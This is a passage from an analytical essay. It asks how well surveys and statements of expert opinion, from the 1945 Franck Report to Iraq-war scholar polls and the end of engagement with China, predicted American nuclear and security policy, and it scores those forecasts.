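Some 83% chose an option with a demonstration before full use, but 87% chose an option that allowed military use. A forecaster could therefore have reported this ballot as strong support for either restraint or using the bomb. The most popular option was also ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean anything from an explosion over a bay to the destruction of a base. In August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki without a demonstration, which most resembles the first option, which 15% had chosen.

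The government had its own panel of four physicists, and policy matched their advice. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that fellow scientists disagreed, but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also said they had no special competence in political or military problems. On June 21 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, sided with the panel, according to the Department of Energy.

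But the panel may not have changed anything. The Nuclear Museum notes that the Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Stimson may never have seen the Franck Report, since an aide falsely told Franck that Stimson was out of town. Arthur Compton, one of the four panel members, attached a cover sheet criticising the report. The Chicago ballot came too late to influence the committee.

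Franck and colleagues also made forecasts, some of them very good. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. They did worse on their own technology, expecting a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years, when the first test explosion, five weeks later, was roughly that size. They did worst on politics. They were certain that Americans, once they understood such weapons, would support every attempt to make their use impossible, but in a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the bombings.

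### International control, 1946

In the spring of 1946, a group of consultants including Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It proposed an international authority that would own all material that could be used to make a bomb. According to the Department of Energy, the consultants thought inspections and policing alone would not work. President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate at the United Nations, and Baruch added penalties that no country could veto.

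A survey of atomic scientists in spring 1946 would probably have found strong support for international control. International control was the official American position by June 14, when Baruch presented his plan, so the survey would have predicted what American policymakers said they wanted, but not whether other countries would agree to it. On December 30 the UN's atomic energy commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *International Control* describes it as a dead letter by early 1947.

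Soviet scientists may have had some influence on what Soviet leaders said. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes an October 1946 letter in which Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his country appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. Meanwhile he continued the crash programme to build a bomb that he had started in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet side, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

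### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing weapons. All eight members who attended the meeting of the General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed such an effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, also condemned it on ethical grounds, but wanted to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it.

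The six opposed the programme itself, though later accounts often describe them as advising against only a crash programme. Oppenheimer conceded this under questioning at his 1954 security clearance hearing, in an exchange that Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed.

Other well-informed people disagreed with the advisory committee. In a memorandum to Truman, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, David Lilienthal, described a split among its five commissioners (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Three recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb at that time. The other two wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Lilienthal also told Truman that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project" and that equally distinguished people opposed them. A survey would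 therefore have found no support for an all-out effort on the advisory committee, conditional support from two of the five commissioners, and a good deal of enthusiasm around Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the physicists who pressed hardest for the bomb.

Truman asked three officials for advice. Lilienthal was opposed, the defence secretary was in favour and the secretary of state was undecided. Truman had already made up his mind when they met him on January 31, 1950, and the meeting took seven minutes, according to Oxford University Press. He announced only that the commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons. In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

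Lilienthal's memorandum was a better guide to this decision than the scientists' advice. Members of a congressional subcommittee had just visited the weapons laboratories and wanted an immediate programme at the highest priority. Commissioner Gordon Dean argued that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, which a president would find hard to defend to voters. Physics Today's *About Secrecy* (1950) observed that public debate over the bomb's morality usually ended with the conclusion that "if possible it must be made".

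The committee's technical forecasts were mixed. It gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and the United States exploded its first thermonuclear device after three. If "better than even" meant 60%, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, which is respectable. But the majority thought it by no means certain that the Soviet Union would have such a bomb within a decade. The Soviets tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion in 1953, and a full two-stage weapon in 1955. The commissioners, who had expected the Soviets to take about as long as the Americans, were much closer than the majority.

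Some of the experts then came around to the government's policy. Oppenheimer dropped his opposition after Teller's work in 1951 showed that a hydrogen bomb was feasible, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. A forecaster who first surveyed the advisers in 1952 might have found them broadly in line with the government and concluded that their views had shaped its policy. The advisers' earlier success would not have been much help either, because Oppenheimer and Fermi had both sat on the panel whose advice matched policy in 1945, and Truman overruled both less than five years later.

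### A theory of stability

By the late 1950s general disarmament had made little progress, and some specialists had begun to ask how two hostile countries could keep their nuclear weapons without stumbling into war. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, President Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House as his Science Advisory Committee. Its members included Rabi, the physicist Herbert York and the engineer Jerome Wiesner. In a passage quoted in Adler (1992), *The emergence of cooperation*, Wiesner traces his involvement to a government study of defence against nuclear attack, whose staff he had directed. The study convinced him that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union tried to match American efforts.

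Separately, Albert Wohlstetter and other analysts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, were studying whether American bombers and missiles could survive a surprise attack. In 1960 scientists, economists and lawyers from Harvard and MIT discussed both subjects in seminars in Cambridge, Massachusetts. That autumn the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control. Adler reports that an enlarged edition of 20,000 copies sold out and went into a second printing, which was unprecedented for such a specialised work.

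Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who took part in the Cambridge discussions, gave one of the clearest statements of the new theory in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, in limiting its violence if it comes, and in spending less on preparing for it. Cooperation might mean having fewer weapons, but might also mean having different ones, because the greatest danger came from weapons an enemy could destroy before their owner used them.

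Invented numbers show why. Suppose that each side has 100 missiles and that a surprise attack would destroy 80 of the other side's. A country that strikes first then faces 20 missiles in reply, while a country that waits and is hit faces 100. If its leader counts each arriving missile as one unit of damage, and puts the chance that the enemy is about to attack at $p$, then waiting has an expected cost of $100p$ and striking first costs 20. Striking first looks better whenever

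$$p > \frac{20}{100} = 20\%.$$

In a crisis, a leader might well believe that. The enemy's leader can make the same calculation, which gives both more reason to be afraid. If the missiles are in submarines and a surprise attack destroys only 10 of them, the threshold rises to 90%, and both sides can risk waiting.

Suppose one country in the example with vulnerable missiles also has a defence that can shoot down 15 incoming missiles. If that country waits and is hit, 85 missiles still get through. If it strikes first, only 5 of the surviving 20 do. Its threshold for attacking falls from 20% to 5/85, or about 6%. The defence makes striking first more attractive because it stops most of a weakened reply but little of a full attack. Arms controllers concluded that each side should protect its missiles and leave its cities undefended.

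Most senior officers found this odd, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes. It seemed to imply that the United States shouldn't aim at Soviet missiles, or defend its own people even if it could. Not all civilian specialists accepted the theory either. Adler describes rival groups who wanted complete disarmament or world government, and strategists had been arguing since 1946 about whether anyone could fight and win a nuclear war. A survey of specialists in 1960 would probably have found several schools of thought, none clearly dominant.

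### Arms controllers in office

John F. Kennedy won the presidency that November by about 0.2% of the popular vote and recruited heavily from Cambridge. Wiesner became his science adviser, John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor, joined the Pentagon, and Schelling consulted for the government. Halperin took a Pentagon job later, under President Johnson. The new views therefore reached the White House mainly because new officials replaced old ones. A forecaster in mid-1960 could reasonably have predicted that the White House would consider these ideas if Kennedy won, but could hardly have been confident that he would win.

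Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961, which gave arms control a permanent staff. Yet the Kennedy administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although Wiesner and others in the White House argued that far fewer would be enough. Experts in office still lost some arguments, especially to the armed forces and their supporters in Congress.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 triggered the next two agreements. Diplomatic messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to arrive while the two governments were close to war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". Schelling was among those who had already proposed one. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows well, since specialists had a cheap and uncontroversial proposal ready when a crisis made leaders want it.

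The test-ban treaty of August 1963 followed expert opinion less closely. Many of the scientific advisers wanted to ban all nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections each would allow on its territory, so they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. A forecaster who had predicted a test ban from expert opinion would have been right to expect a treaty but mostly wrong about how much testing it would stop.

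### Missile defence, 1964–72

Missile defence was the main test of the theory of stability, because accepting the theory meant that governments had to give up something that looked purely protective. In early 1964 two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a conference in India, one of the Pugwash meetings between scientists from both blocs. That November the Soviet Union paraded what appeared to be a missile-defence system through Moscow.

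In January 1967 President Johnson asked the past and present White House science advisers and Pentagon research directors whether the United States should deploy a defence against a Soviet attack. York later recalled that all of them said no, though they differed over a smaller system aimed at China. In June, Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara said that defences would only drive both sides to build more missiles. Kosygin angrily rejected the idea, saying that defending one's people was moral.

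McNamara accepted the experts' theory, but in September he announced a light defence called Sentinel, which he justified by the threat from China. Johnson faced an election the following year and pressure from Congress and the military. A forecaster could have learned something from the advisers' January answers about the kind of system the government would choose, but not that it would deploy one.

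The scientists then took their case to Congress and the public. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured missile defence, complained that about 90% of the scientists who normally spoke in public or consulted part-time on defence opposed it. President Nixon redesigned Sentinel in 1969 to protect missile silos and renamed it Safeguard. That August the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to block spending on Safeguard. The amendment failed, with Vice President Spiro Agnew also voting against it, and the programme went ahead.

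Soviet policy had changed by then. In June 1968 Gromyko, now foreign minister, said that his government was ready to discuss limits on defensive as well as offensive weapons. During the talks that followed, Soviet negotiators proposed a treaty on missile defence alone, and the Americans insisted on including offensive missiles. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two small defensive sites. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. The United States withdrew from the treaty thirty years later.

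### Scoring the experts

Some of these episodes have a rough figure for expert support. A naive forecaster might use that figure as the probability that the government would do what the experts wanted. The table compares the squared error of this forecast with that of a persistence forecast (lower is better).

| What the experts wanted | Expert support | Did it happen? | Naive forecast's error | Persistence forecast's error |
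|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the bomb before full use, 1945 | 83% | No | 0.69 | 0 |
| Make no all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb, 1950 | 100% | No | 1.00 | 1 |
| Stop deploying missile defences, 1969 | 90% | No | 0.81 | 0 |
| Limit missile defences by treaty, 1972 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 1 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.63** | **0.50** |

Both scores are much worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Four cases can't establish how well experts predict policy in general, and the figures are crude. Kahn's estimate was only his own, and the advisory committee was a small group the government had picked.

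The last two rows use the same expert opinion, which predicted policy terribly for 1969 and almost perfectly for 1972. In 1967, the scientists' views were a good guide to whether the United States would *ever* accept limits on missile defence, but a misleading guide to what it would do within two years.

### Adler's explanation

Emanuel Adler thinks the experts caused the 1972 treaty, in the sense that governments would not have had the idea without them. In his account, American specialists first invented the theory of stability. American politicians then selected it from competing theories and based their negotiations on it. Finally, it spread to the Soviet Union through diplomacy and meetings between scientists. Nobody had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had no experience to show them what would cause or prevent one. They had to rely on abstract models, which the experts supplied.

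Selection is the hardest step in this sequence to forecast. Expert opinion shows which ideas are available, but politicians choose among them, partly for reasons unrelated to the ideas' quality. The theory did outlast the politicians who first chose it, since Nixon, who had lost to Kennedy in 1960, signed the treaty in 1972.

Adler also found that the arms-control community was a coalition of factions that shared some common ground against their rivals. Some of its scientists still preferred disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure, while economists such as Schelling cared more about the incentives to strike first. These divisions count somewhat against Cross's hypothesis that more cohesive communities have more influence, although members of the factions met often and many had worked together on military projects. A survey that covered only policy would have made the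 group look more united than it was, because members could agree on a treaty and still disagree about what should come next.

### Scientists across borders, or state interest?

The Soviet change of mind on arms control is the hardest part of this history to explain. Adler's sources disagree even about when Soviet military thinking began to shift. One dates it to the end of 1966, another to 1964–65. In the early 1960s, RAND's specialists had found that Soviet military planners had no interest in the American approach to arms control. Pugwash conferences had met since 1957, and a smaller Soviet-American study group met for ten years from 1965.

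The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that such contacts mattered, and that how much they mattered depended on the structure of the Soviet state. Power was so centralised that foreign ideas had very few ways to reach the leaders, but if a scientist they trusted persuaded them, they could change policy quickly and without a public fight. When the Soviet system opened up in the late 1980s, more people could promote new ideas but found it harder to get them implemented. On this account, a broad survey of Soviet scientists in 1967 would have been nearly useless to a forecaster, who needed to know what the few people with access to the leaders thought and whether the leaders were listening to them.

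Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged the Soviet leadership in July 1967, a month after the Glassboro summit, to accept the American proposal on missile defence. He also asked permission to publish an article about it. They refused. A year later, their public position was close to the one he had recommended. He may have influenced them, or they may have changed their position for other reasons.

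Soviet leaders certainly had other reasons, and Adler lists several. They thought the Americans were well ahead in technology and saw that missiles carrying several warheads were about to change the balance. They wanted to lock in nuclear parity with the United States, improve relations with the West and save money for the civilian economy. Parity alone could explain much of the timing. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, so it had little reason to freeze the competition, but by 1970 it had roughly caught up.

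Cost doesn't clearly favour either explanation. Leaders had reason to abandon missile defence if an attacker could overwhelm it with extra warheads for less than the defence cost, but they had learned largely from scientists that this was so. The experts may have worked out what was in the two countries' interests, and the governments may then have pursued those interests as they ordinarily would.

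The terms of the agreements give some support to the state-interest side. The 1972 agreements restricted missile defences, which both governments had begun to doubt, but let each side put more warheads on its missiles, which many arms controllers wanted to stop. In 1963 the governments had given up the tests they could do without and kept the underground tests their weapons designers needed. In both cases experts were better at predicting which ideas governments would use than how far they would take them, and governments stopped at about the point where their militaries would have lost something they valued.

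### Choosing the winners afterwards

Anyone who studies the arms controllers because their ideas became policy has selected them for success. Suppose that four camps competed in 1960, advocating arms control, military superiority, disarmament and world government, and that each was equally likely to be the one whose programme was adopted. A historian writing in 1972 would be certain to find a camp that had anticipated the policy, but a forecaster who picked a camp in 1960 would have had only a one in four chance of being right. Equal odds understate the forecaster's chances, since world government was never likely, but the historian would be certain to find a match whatever the odds.

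The hydrogen bomb shows a related bias. Teller and Lawrence wanted the weapon in 1949, and their views correctly predicted Truman's decision to pursue it. People seldom cite them as evidence that experts lead policymakers, perhaps because many who write about the episode think the two were wrong. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York later judged that the committee Truman overruled had been basically correct. York knew the subject well, having run a weapons laboratory, but he had also spent years arguing for arms control. Even if he was right, a forecaster who relied on the committee's opinion in 1949 would have been wrong about Truman's decision.

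A forecaster can avoid some of this by choosing the experts in advance, using a rule that doesn't depend on who later wins. One such rule is to follow the government's senior scientific advisers. A forecaster who did so would have been right in 1945, when following Compton's panel, and wrong in 1949, when following the General Advisory Committee. In January 1967 the forecaster would have followed the men who told Johnson not to build a defence against Soviet missiles, and their advice would have looked wrong for the next five years.

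## How long does agreement among security experts last, and what ends it?

The scientists who told President Johnson not to build a missile defence waited five years for a treaty that matched their advice. A forecaster also needs to know how long policy will keep matching expert advice. The match can end because the experts change their minds, which a new survey would show, or because the government stops following experts who still agree with one another, which a survey of experts would not show. Several of the best-known security cases since 1972 ended in the second way.

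### The Team B challenge, 1976

Arms control had support from both American parties in the early 1970s. *After New START* (2026) notes that Republican and Democratic administrations both negotiated with Moscow, and the Senate had approved the treaty limiting missile defences almost unanimously. But the experts were already dividing. Albert Wohlstetter's work at RAND on vulnerable bombers had contributed to the theory behind the treaty, yet in 1974 he accused the CIA of systematically underestimating Soviet missile deployments, according to a 1993 article quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*.

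The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers that included Edward Teller, had the same suspicion. In 1975 its chairman asked President Ford to let outsiders compete with the government analysts who wrote the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The CIA's director, William Colby, put the idea off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it. Three outside panels, together called Team B, then examined the same data the analysts had used.

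Two of the panels dealt with technical questions, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes their exchanges with the analysts as constructive. The third, led by the historian Richard Pipes, was asked to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the official estimates implied, according to extracts in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025). The Senate committee found that the choice of members had settled this panel's conclusions in advance. The intelligence agencies also sent fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious opponents. Senator Gary Hart went further than his colleagues and called the exercise "camouflage" for an attempt to make the official estimate bleaker.

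The committee didn't try to judge who was right about the Soviet Union, but it rejected a newspaper's claim that Team B had completely reversed the official estimate. Team B's immediate effect on the analysts was therefore probably modest. According to the 1993 article, it had a larger effect later, when its reports provided the intellectual foundation for the arms build-up that began near the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency and accelerated under Ronald Reagan.

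Other causes were at work by then. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 was a trigger event, meaning an accident, crisis, demonstration or public warning that moves policymakers' views quickly. In January 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on a second treaty limiting offensive missiles, which he had signed the previous June. Much of the remaining change came from the replacement of officials, since Reagan won the 1980 election and brought Pipes onto the White House staff. Team B's views in 1976 were therefore a good guide to what officials would say in 1981, but a bad guide to 1987, when Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles.

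### Physicists and the missile shield, 1983–93

In March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to develop a system that could destroy ballistic missiles before they reached the United States. The resulting programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". Many physicists opposed it, and this time there was a proper survey. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, paid a polling firm to telephone 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported the results in 1986. The physicists thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, and those who said they knew most about it opposed it most strongly.

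Their answers depended a great deal on what the government proposed to do.

| Activity | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic laboratory research | 77% | 21% |
| Testing SDI systems | 43% | 49% |
| Deploying SDI systems | 23% | 62% |

Other counts made the opposition look more lopsided. William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences living in the United States, and 461 replied against the programme and 20 in favour. Opponents were therefore 96% of those who took a side, compared with 65% in the telephone survey's question about the right direction. Academy members may have been more hostile than ordinary physicists, but Shurcliff had also told them in the first sentence of his letter that SDI was "doomed to failure", and only 36% wrote back. Petitions have a similar weakness. Some 6,500 scientists pledged to refuse SDI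 money, but even the programme's opponents didn't expect this to cripple it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*.

The American Physical Society also set up a study group on lasers and particle beams, the weapons expected to play a crucial part in the shield. Its 17 members included scientists from the Air Force's weapons laboratory and from Sandia, a nuclear-weapons laboratory. Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis set out in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* how far the technology had to go. One type of ultraviolet laser had produced pulses of about 10 kilojoules, when a weapon would need at least 100 megajoules, ten thousand times as much. The group estimated that even in the best circumstances, scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research just to know whether such weapons could work, though it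 didn't call a shield impossible.

Supporters of SDI had experts too. *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987) recounts that Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, published a more optimistic 70-page paper within weeks. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* complained that the group had not justified its estimate of a decade. About 90 scientists, half of them physicists, joined a committee in favour of the programme. They were a small minority, but a politician who wanted to support SDI needed only a few credible experts to cite.

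Congress kept funding research, but at a lower level than Reagan wanted. It cut his 1987 request from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, according to The Scientist's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*. In 1993, with no shield deployed, the Clinton administration closed the SDI office and gave its successor a smaller job, mainly defence against shorter-range missiles.

Over ten years the government did roughly what most physicists in the survey wanted, which was to do research but not deploy the system. Anyone who had summarised the survey as "physicists oppose SDI" and expected the programme to end soon would have been wrong. The physicists' views were not the only reason for this outcome. Members of Congress knew of the technical doubts, but they also resented the administration's attempt to reinterpret the 1972 treaty, and by 1993 the Soviet Union no longer existed.

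### Leaving the treaty, 2002

Many scientists still opposed a national missile defence in 2000. That July, 50 American Nobel laureates signed a letter urging President Clinton not to deploy one, and in September he left the decision to his successor. George W. Bush won the election and gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it did in June 2002. The letter is weaker evidence of a consensus than the 1986 survey because it doesn't show what share of the field agreed.

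A forecaster would have learned more from watching the Senate than from watching security experts. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld challenged the prevailing expert view, warning that North Korea or Iran could have a missile capable of reaching the United States within about five years of deciding to build one. Six weeks later, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. In March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 to make it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. Some of those senators had opposed earlier deployment bills, so the commission's warning and the North Korean launch seem to have changed their minds.

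A change of officials then ended the treaty. It had survived three changes of party in the White House, in 1977, 1981 and 1993, but not the fourth, when Rumsfeld became defence secretary. The attacks of September 2001 probably made leaving politically easier, but Bush had already promised during his campaign to build a missile defence, with or without the treaty. American politicians have since become more ambitious about missile defence. The Trump administration's planned system, Golden Dome, will cost an estimated $1.2 trillion, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

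### Securing Soviet weapons, 1991

Experts had much quicker success when the Soviet Union collapsed. Its nuclear weapons were spread across several republics, its central government was losing control, and American leaders had no policy for this. After the failed coup of August 1991, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed $1 billion in aid to the Soviet Union, but dropped the plan because other members of Congress objected. That November Ashton Carter, who had led a Harvard study of what might happen to the weapons, briefed Nunn, Senator Richard Lugar and other senators. Within days the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a narrower programme, worth up to $400 million, to help secure and dismantle the weapons.

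The Nunn-Lugar programme is one of the better examples of an epistemic community at work. In *Politics and the Bomb*, Kutchesfahani traces it to a network of American and Soviet specialists. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis on American-Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, similarly identifies contacts made before the end of the Cold War as one of the biggest reasons for the early successes. This fits Haas's account of expert influence and Kingdon's account of policy windows.

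Ashton Carter and another of the specialists, William Perry, who had taken part in the November briefings, joined the Pentagon in 1993 and ran the programme they had promoted. The network's influence faded later in the decade, as Russian scientists lost their funding and bureaucratic interests widened divisions among the specialists. The original agreement with Russia lapsed in 2013.

This was also an unusually easy case. The money was a tiny part of the American defence budget, and neither Washington nor Moscow wanted stray warheads. Unlike the opponents of missile defence, the experts weren't asking either government to give up something its armed forces valued.

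### Former officials call for abolition, 2007

In January 2007, four former senior American officials called for the elimination of all nuclear weapons. George Shultz and Henry Kissinger had been secretaries of state, William Perry had been defence secretary, and Sam Nunn had chaired the Senate's armed services committee. In *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2007), they argued that deterrence was becoming less effective and more dangerous as more states, and possibly terrorists, acquired the bomb. A year later, *Toward a Nuclear-Free World* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2008) listed 14 other former secretaries of state, defence secretaries and national security advisers who had indicated general support.

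This apparent conversion was remarkable because abolishing nuclear weapons had shocked specialists in deterrence when Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed it at Reykjavik in 1986. But the converts had already left office and no longer had to answer to allies, generals or voters. A list of supporters also leaves out people who declined to join. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, and John Deutch, a former director of the CIA, published a rebuttal in November 2007 that dismissed disarmament as a fantasy.

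Official language changed quickly. In 2009, according to Time's *Gorbachev, Shultz, Nunn, Perry Urge a Nuclear-Free World*, President Obama called for a "world without nuclear weapons" and agreed with Russia's president, Dmitri Medvedev, to work towards it. The next year they signed New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. A forecast that a president would adopt the goal and take a step towards it would have come true within about three years.

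Most of the other steps that Shultz and colleagues proposed have gone badly:

- They wanted to take missiles off short warning. SIPRI estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were still on high alert in January 2026.
- They wanted to eliminate short-range weapons designed for forward deployment. Britain has instead decided to buy aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, and the United States is adding new weapons of this general kind.
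- They wanted the Senate to approve the treaty banning all nuclear tests. It hasn't, and President Trump has threatened to resume testing.
- They wanted all nuclear states to reduce their forces substantially. All nine are modernising them, and China's arsenal has grown to about 620 warheads.

The world total of nuclear warheads has fallen since 2007, to about 12,187, because Russia and the United States have dismantled retired warheads faster than states have deployed new ones. SIPRI expects that trend to reverse.

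New START's survival depended heavily on who was president. Trump had not extended it when he left office in January 2021, and Joe Biden extended it for five years within two weeks of taking office. In September 2025, with Trump back in office, Russia offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year without inspections. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but apparently never replied to Russia, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no binding limits on their arsenals and no active talks about new ones, as the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that month.

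On the day the treaty expired, Trump called for a better one, and he has spoken for years of "denuclearization". But his government will consider new limits only if China accepts them too, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, and China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. When Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, the three leaders declared that nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms-control negotiations, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. The former officials' appeal thus predicted leaders' statements about nuclear weapons better than their actions.

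### Scholars and the Iraq war

University scholars' opposition to the invasion of Iraq is one of the best-documented cases of a government ignoring expert agreement. The fullest data come from surveys of international relations scholars at American universities. *International Relations Scholars, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Iraq War* (Long, Maliniak and colleagues, 2013) reports that 78% of respondents in 2004 said they had opposed the decision to go to war, and 15% said they had supported it. The Senate had authorised the war in October 2002 by 77 votes to 23.

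Faulty memory probably explains little of this opposition. The later surveys had similar results in 2006, when Iraq was sliding into civil war, and in 2008, after the violence had fallen. If the answers had mainly reflected hindsight, they should have changed with the news, as the public's did. There is also a little evidence from before the invasion. In September 2002, 33 prominent scholars paid for a newspaper advertisement against the war.

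Liberal politics explains only part of the scholars' opposition to the war. In 2004, 69% of the scholars called themselves liberal and 13% conservative. 58% of the conservative scholars had supported the war, but their support was about 20 points lower than that of conservatives in the general public.

Scholars' answers about Iraq probably reflect both a judgement about Iraq and a general reluctance to use force without allies. If scholars opposed nearly every war, their opposition to the Iraq war would carry little information, but Long and colleagues reject that explanation. In 2008, 57% of scholars thought that moving troops from Iraq to Afghanistan would make the United States safer, and in 2006, 53% would have backed military action against North Korea if the United Nations had authorised it. However, *The Peacenik Profession* cites a later survey in which between about 63% and 85% of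 scholars opposed using American forces in each of five situations, including one in which Iran had certainly built a nuclear weapon.

Officials could easily have missed the consensus. Long and colleagues rated 739 opinion articles from three national newspapers about an invasion, on a scale from 1 (anti-war) to 5 (pro-war). The average across the papers was 3.3. International-relations scholars wrote only 5% of the articles, and their articles averaged 3.1. These scholars were much more favourable to the war than their colleagues. A forecaster who judged expert opinion from newspapers would have concluded that the experts were evenly divided.

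Better publicity might not have changed the decision. In Haas's account, experts' influence depends on policymakers being uncertain, and the Bush administration showed little uncertainty in public. It also had its own advisers who wanted the war. One was Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists him among those present when Team B began its work.

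The scholars' opinion in 2003 did not predict that year's policy, but it did anticipate the direction many politicians would move over the next five years. Public support for the war fell below half around the end of 2005, and several senators who had voted for it later called their votes a mistake. In 2008 voters elected Obama, who had opposed the war from the start, and American troops left Iraq at the end of 2011, though some returned in 2014. The politicians moved mainly because the war went badly, as the scholars had expected, and there is little sign that the scholars persuaded them.

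### The end of engagement with China

In the China case, the experts themselves changed their minds. From Richard Nixon's visit in 1972 to the end of Obama's presidency, American governments of both parties pursued a policy they called engagement, which meant drawing China into trade and international institutions. Many of its supporters hoped this would make China more open at home and more cooperative abroad. In 2000 the Senate approved permanent normal trade relations with China by 83 to 15, and the House did so by a narrower 237 to 197.

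The evidence that experts agreed is mostly indirect. Presidents kept appointing people who defended engagement with China, and most of the prominent advisers on China supported it in some form. Some experts always dissented. John Mearsheimer, for instance, argued in 2001 that a richer China would try to dominate Asia and that the United States should want its growth to slow.

Official policy changed in December 2017, when Trump's first national security strategy called the premise behind engagement mostly false. Three months later two former Obama officials, Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington had overestimated its ability to shape China's path. Both took senior posts under Biden, who had voted for the trade bill in 2000. As president, Biden kept most of Trump's tariffs and restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China.

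Trump's election seems to have hastened the shift in American policy toward China, but the shift lasted when Democrats returned to power because experts and officials had changed their minds. No single event persuaded them. Over the same years, they watched China build military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea, tighten political control at home and support its own companies against foreign competitors. A survey of China specialists in 2012 would probably have given little warning of the shift. By 2018 the specialists' new views were a sign of what a Democratic administration would do, partly because some of those specialists would serve in it.

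Patrick Porter's argument that the American foreign-policy establishment rarely changes its mind needs some qualification, because the establishment abandoned a policy that had lasted 45 years. Porter could reasonably answer that it changed its method but kept its goal of American primacy.

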